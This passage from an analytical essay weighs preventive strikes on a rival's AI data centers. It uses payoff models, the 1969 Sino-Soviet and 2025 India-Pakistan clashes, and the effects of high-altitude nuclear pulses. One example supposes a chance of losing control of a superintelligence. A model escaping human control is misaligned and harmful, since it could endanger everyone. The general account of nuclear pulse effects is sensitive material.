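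If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to it, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one in nine. These payoffs are only illustrative, but under them the countries need very little trust. An attack on one of them could destroy even that, and inspectors would need months to restore it. The offer would be far more believable if the attacker had stopped its own project before the strike, as Yudkowsky proposed for the countries in his moratorium.

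### What two clashes suggest

Direct fighting between nuclear powers is rare, and two of the clearest cases ended without the use of nuclear weapons. One began in March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union lost 58 men in that month's fighting, and China's losses are still disputed.

The Soviet threat that August to attack China's nuclear sites pushed China into negotiations, but it also frightened Chinese leaders. When a Soviet delegation was due in Beijing in October, many of them left the city for fear that the visit was cover for a surprise nuclear attack. China put its armed forces on alert, including its few nuclear missiles, even though neither side wanted a major war.

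The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 resembles a strike on data centers more closely. On May 7, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held territory. India said that the sites were terrorist camps, that it had avoided military facilities, and that its action was "focused, measured and non-escalatory." Pakistan reported dozens of civilian deaths and shot down Indian aircraft.

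India kept to its declared limits for about a day. On May 8 it attacked Pakistani air defense radars, including one at Lahore. By May 10 it was hitting air bases, and Pakistan was firing missiles at Indian bases. One of the Pakistani bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages the country's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on the afternoon of May 10.

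| | Soviet Union and China, 1969 | India and Pakistan, 2025 | Strike on AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | Border guards | Alleged militant camps | Commercial sites worth billions |
| Place | Disputed border | Inside the rival's territory | Deep inside the rival's territory |
| What the victim stood to lose | A river island | Camps and prestige | Perhaps its future as a great power |
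| Length of the crisis | About seven months | Four days | Unknown |

The conflict between India and Pakistan is evidence both that nuclear powers can limit a war and that strikes can escalate quickly. The two countries bombed each other's air bases and stopped after four days. In that time, the targets went from militant camps to radars to a base near a nuclear headquarters, much as the escalation routes would predict. India and Pakistan had some experience with limited strikes, because India had carried out smaller raids in 2016 and 2019, while the United States and China have none. Larger powers also pressed India and Pakistan to stop, and no country has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing.

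The biggest difference is the value of the targets. Pakistan could accept the loss of nine buildings, which it said were not terrorist camps, and it stopped fighting after four days. A government whose AI industry had been destroyed would find it much harder to stop that soon if it believed the industry would permanently decide its place in the world.

### Nuclear options

Some analysts include nuclear weapons among the ways of stopping a rival's AI. Katzke and Futerman mention a limited attack with small, "tactical" nuclear weapons and point out that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes. Mazarr doubts that conventional weapons could destroy enough targets. None of the three recommends a nuclear attack.

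The most extreme option on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which would not kill anyone directly with heat or blast. Its gamma rays would knock electrons loose from air molecules, mostly 20 to 40 kilometers above the ground. The earth's magnetic field would bend the electrons' paths, and this sudden motion would produce a powerful radio pulse that can burn out electronics. The explosion would also disturb the magnetic field more slowly, driving currents through long power lines that can damage transformers.

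The pulse reaches every point on the ground in line of sight of the explosion. For an explosion 400 kilometers up, this area is a circle with a radius of about 2,200 kilometers. One explosion at that height over Kansas would affect nearly all of the mainland United States and parts of Canada and Mexico.

The damage from a high-altitude nuclear explosion is uncertain. In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The pulse put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away, and the radiation disabled several satellites in the following months. Electronics are far more delicate now, but in 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, projected that one such explosion would cause regional blackouts, not the collapse of the national grid. Steel buildings and buried cables might also protect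 some chips. An attacker could therefore start a nuclear war without disabling all of the rival's compute.

The victim would not see such an attack as limited, even if the bomb killed nobody directly. Its satellites would detect the launch of a nuclear missile perhaps half an hour before the explosion, but it could not know that the bomb was meant to explode high above the country or that no others would follow. The pulse could then damage communications and warning systems, and Acton expects such losses to create pressure to use nuclear weapons. People in hospitals, aircraft and cold houses would begin to die soon afterward.

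A tactical weapon exploding on a remote campus would affect a smaller area, but it would be the first nuclear weapon used in war since 1945. China has promised never to be the first to use one. American land-based missiles fired at China would normally fly over Russia, which would have minutes to judge where they were going. If a government thought the chips were important enough to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons, its rival would struggle to believe that it would attack nothing else.

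### When the risk looks worth taking

A war between the United States and China would be ruinous even without nuclear weapons. David Gompert and colleagues at RAND estimated in 2016 that a severe war lasting a year would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent and the American economy by 5 to 10 percent. The US economy is now about $30 trillion, so it would lose $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion, about the cost of 35 to 70 one-gigawatt data center campuses. China's forces have improved greatly since 2016, so American losses would probably be higher now.

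A leader might accept this risk of war to avoid something worse. Suppose a nuclear war and permanent domination by a rival are equally bad. Then a strike makes sense only if it reduces the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. The reduction is the chance that the rival is actually close to superintelligence, times the chance that it would use it to dominate, times the chance that the strike would prevent this. The numbers below are invented, and they leave out the harm from a conventional war, which would make a strike harder to justify.

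| Leader's belief | Rival is close | Rival would dominate | Strike prevents it | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of disaster | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Acting on an uncertain warning | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Persuaded by Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive | 30% | 5% | 50% | 0.75% |

The leader in the top row would consider bombing prudent, while the leader in the bottom row would consider it insane, even though both have the same missiles and could have the same intelligence. The most optimistic assumption in the table is that a strike would prevent domination half the time. If a strike only delayed the rival by a few months and had a 10 percent chance of preventing domination, the highest acceptable risk in the top row would fall from 40 percent to 8 percent.

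*The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of an American president who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the United States would lose control of a superintelligence it built. The president also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which would be just as bad for the United States. A president concerned only with national survival would build it anyway, even though losing control could kill everyone on Earth. That decision depends on the 20 percent estimate, which is a guess about another government's intentions.

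Such guesses depend on how seriously leaders take AI. Burdette and Demelash examine what would tempt states to fight over it. Import AI, a newsletter that discussed their work, argues that experts who convince politicians that AI will be immensely powerful may also make a preventive attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, because they could then learn of the danger suddenly during a crisis.

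The top row also contains a contradiction. A leader who thinks superintelligence is worth a 40 percent risk of nuclear war has to expect the rival to accept the loss of its own project quietly. But a rival that values superintelligence as highly will take similar risks to save its project or punish the attacker, making nuclear war much more likely than the attacker hoped. If the rival values it much less, it was probably not racing for domination, and the strike was unnecessary.

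The two beliefs can both be true if the rival is racing mainly out of fear. It might then accept the loss if the attacker also gave up its own project. But a rival that would accept those terms after a bombing would probably have accepted them before, and governments could find out by offering them first.
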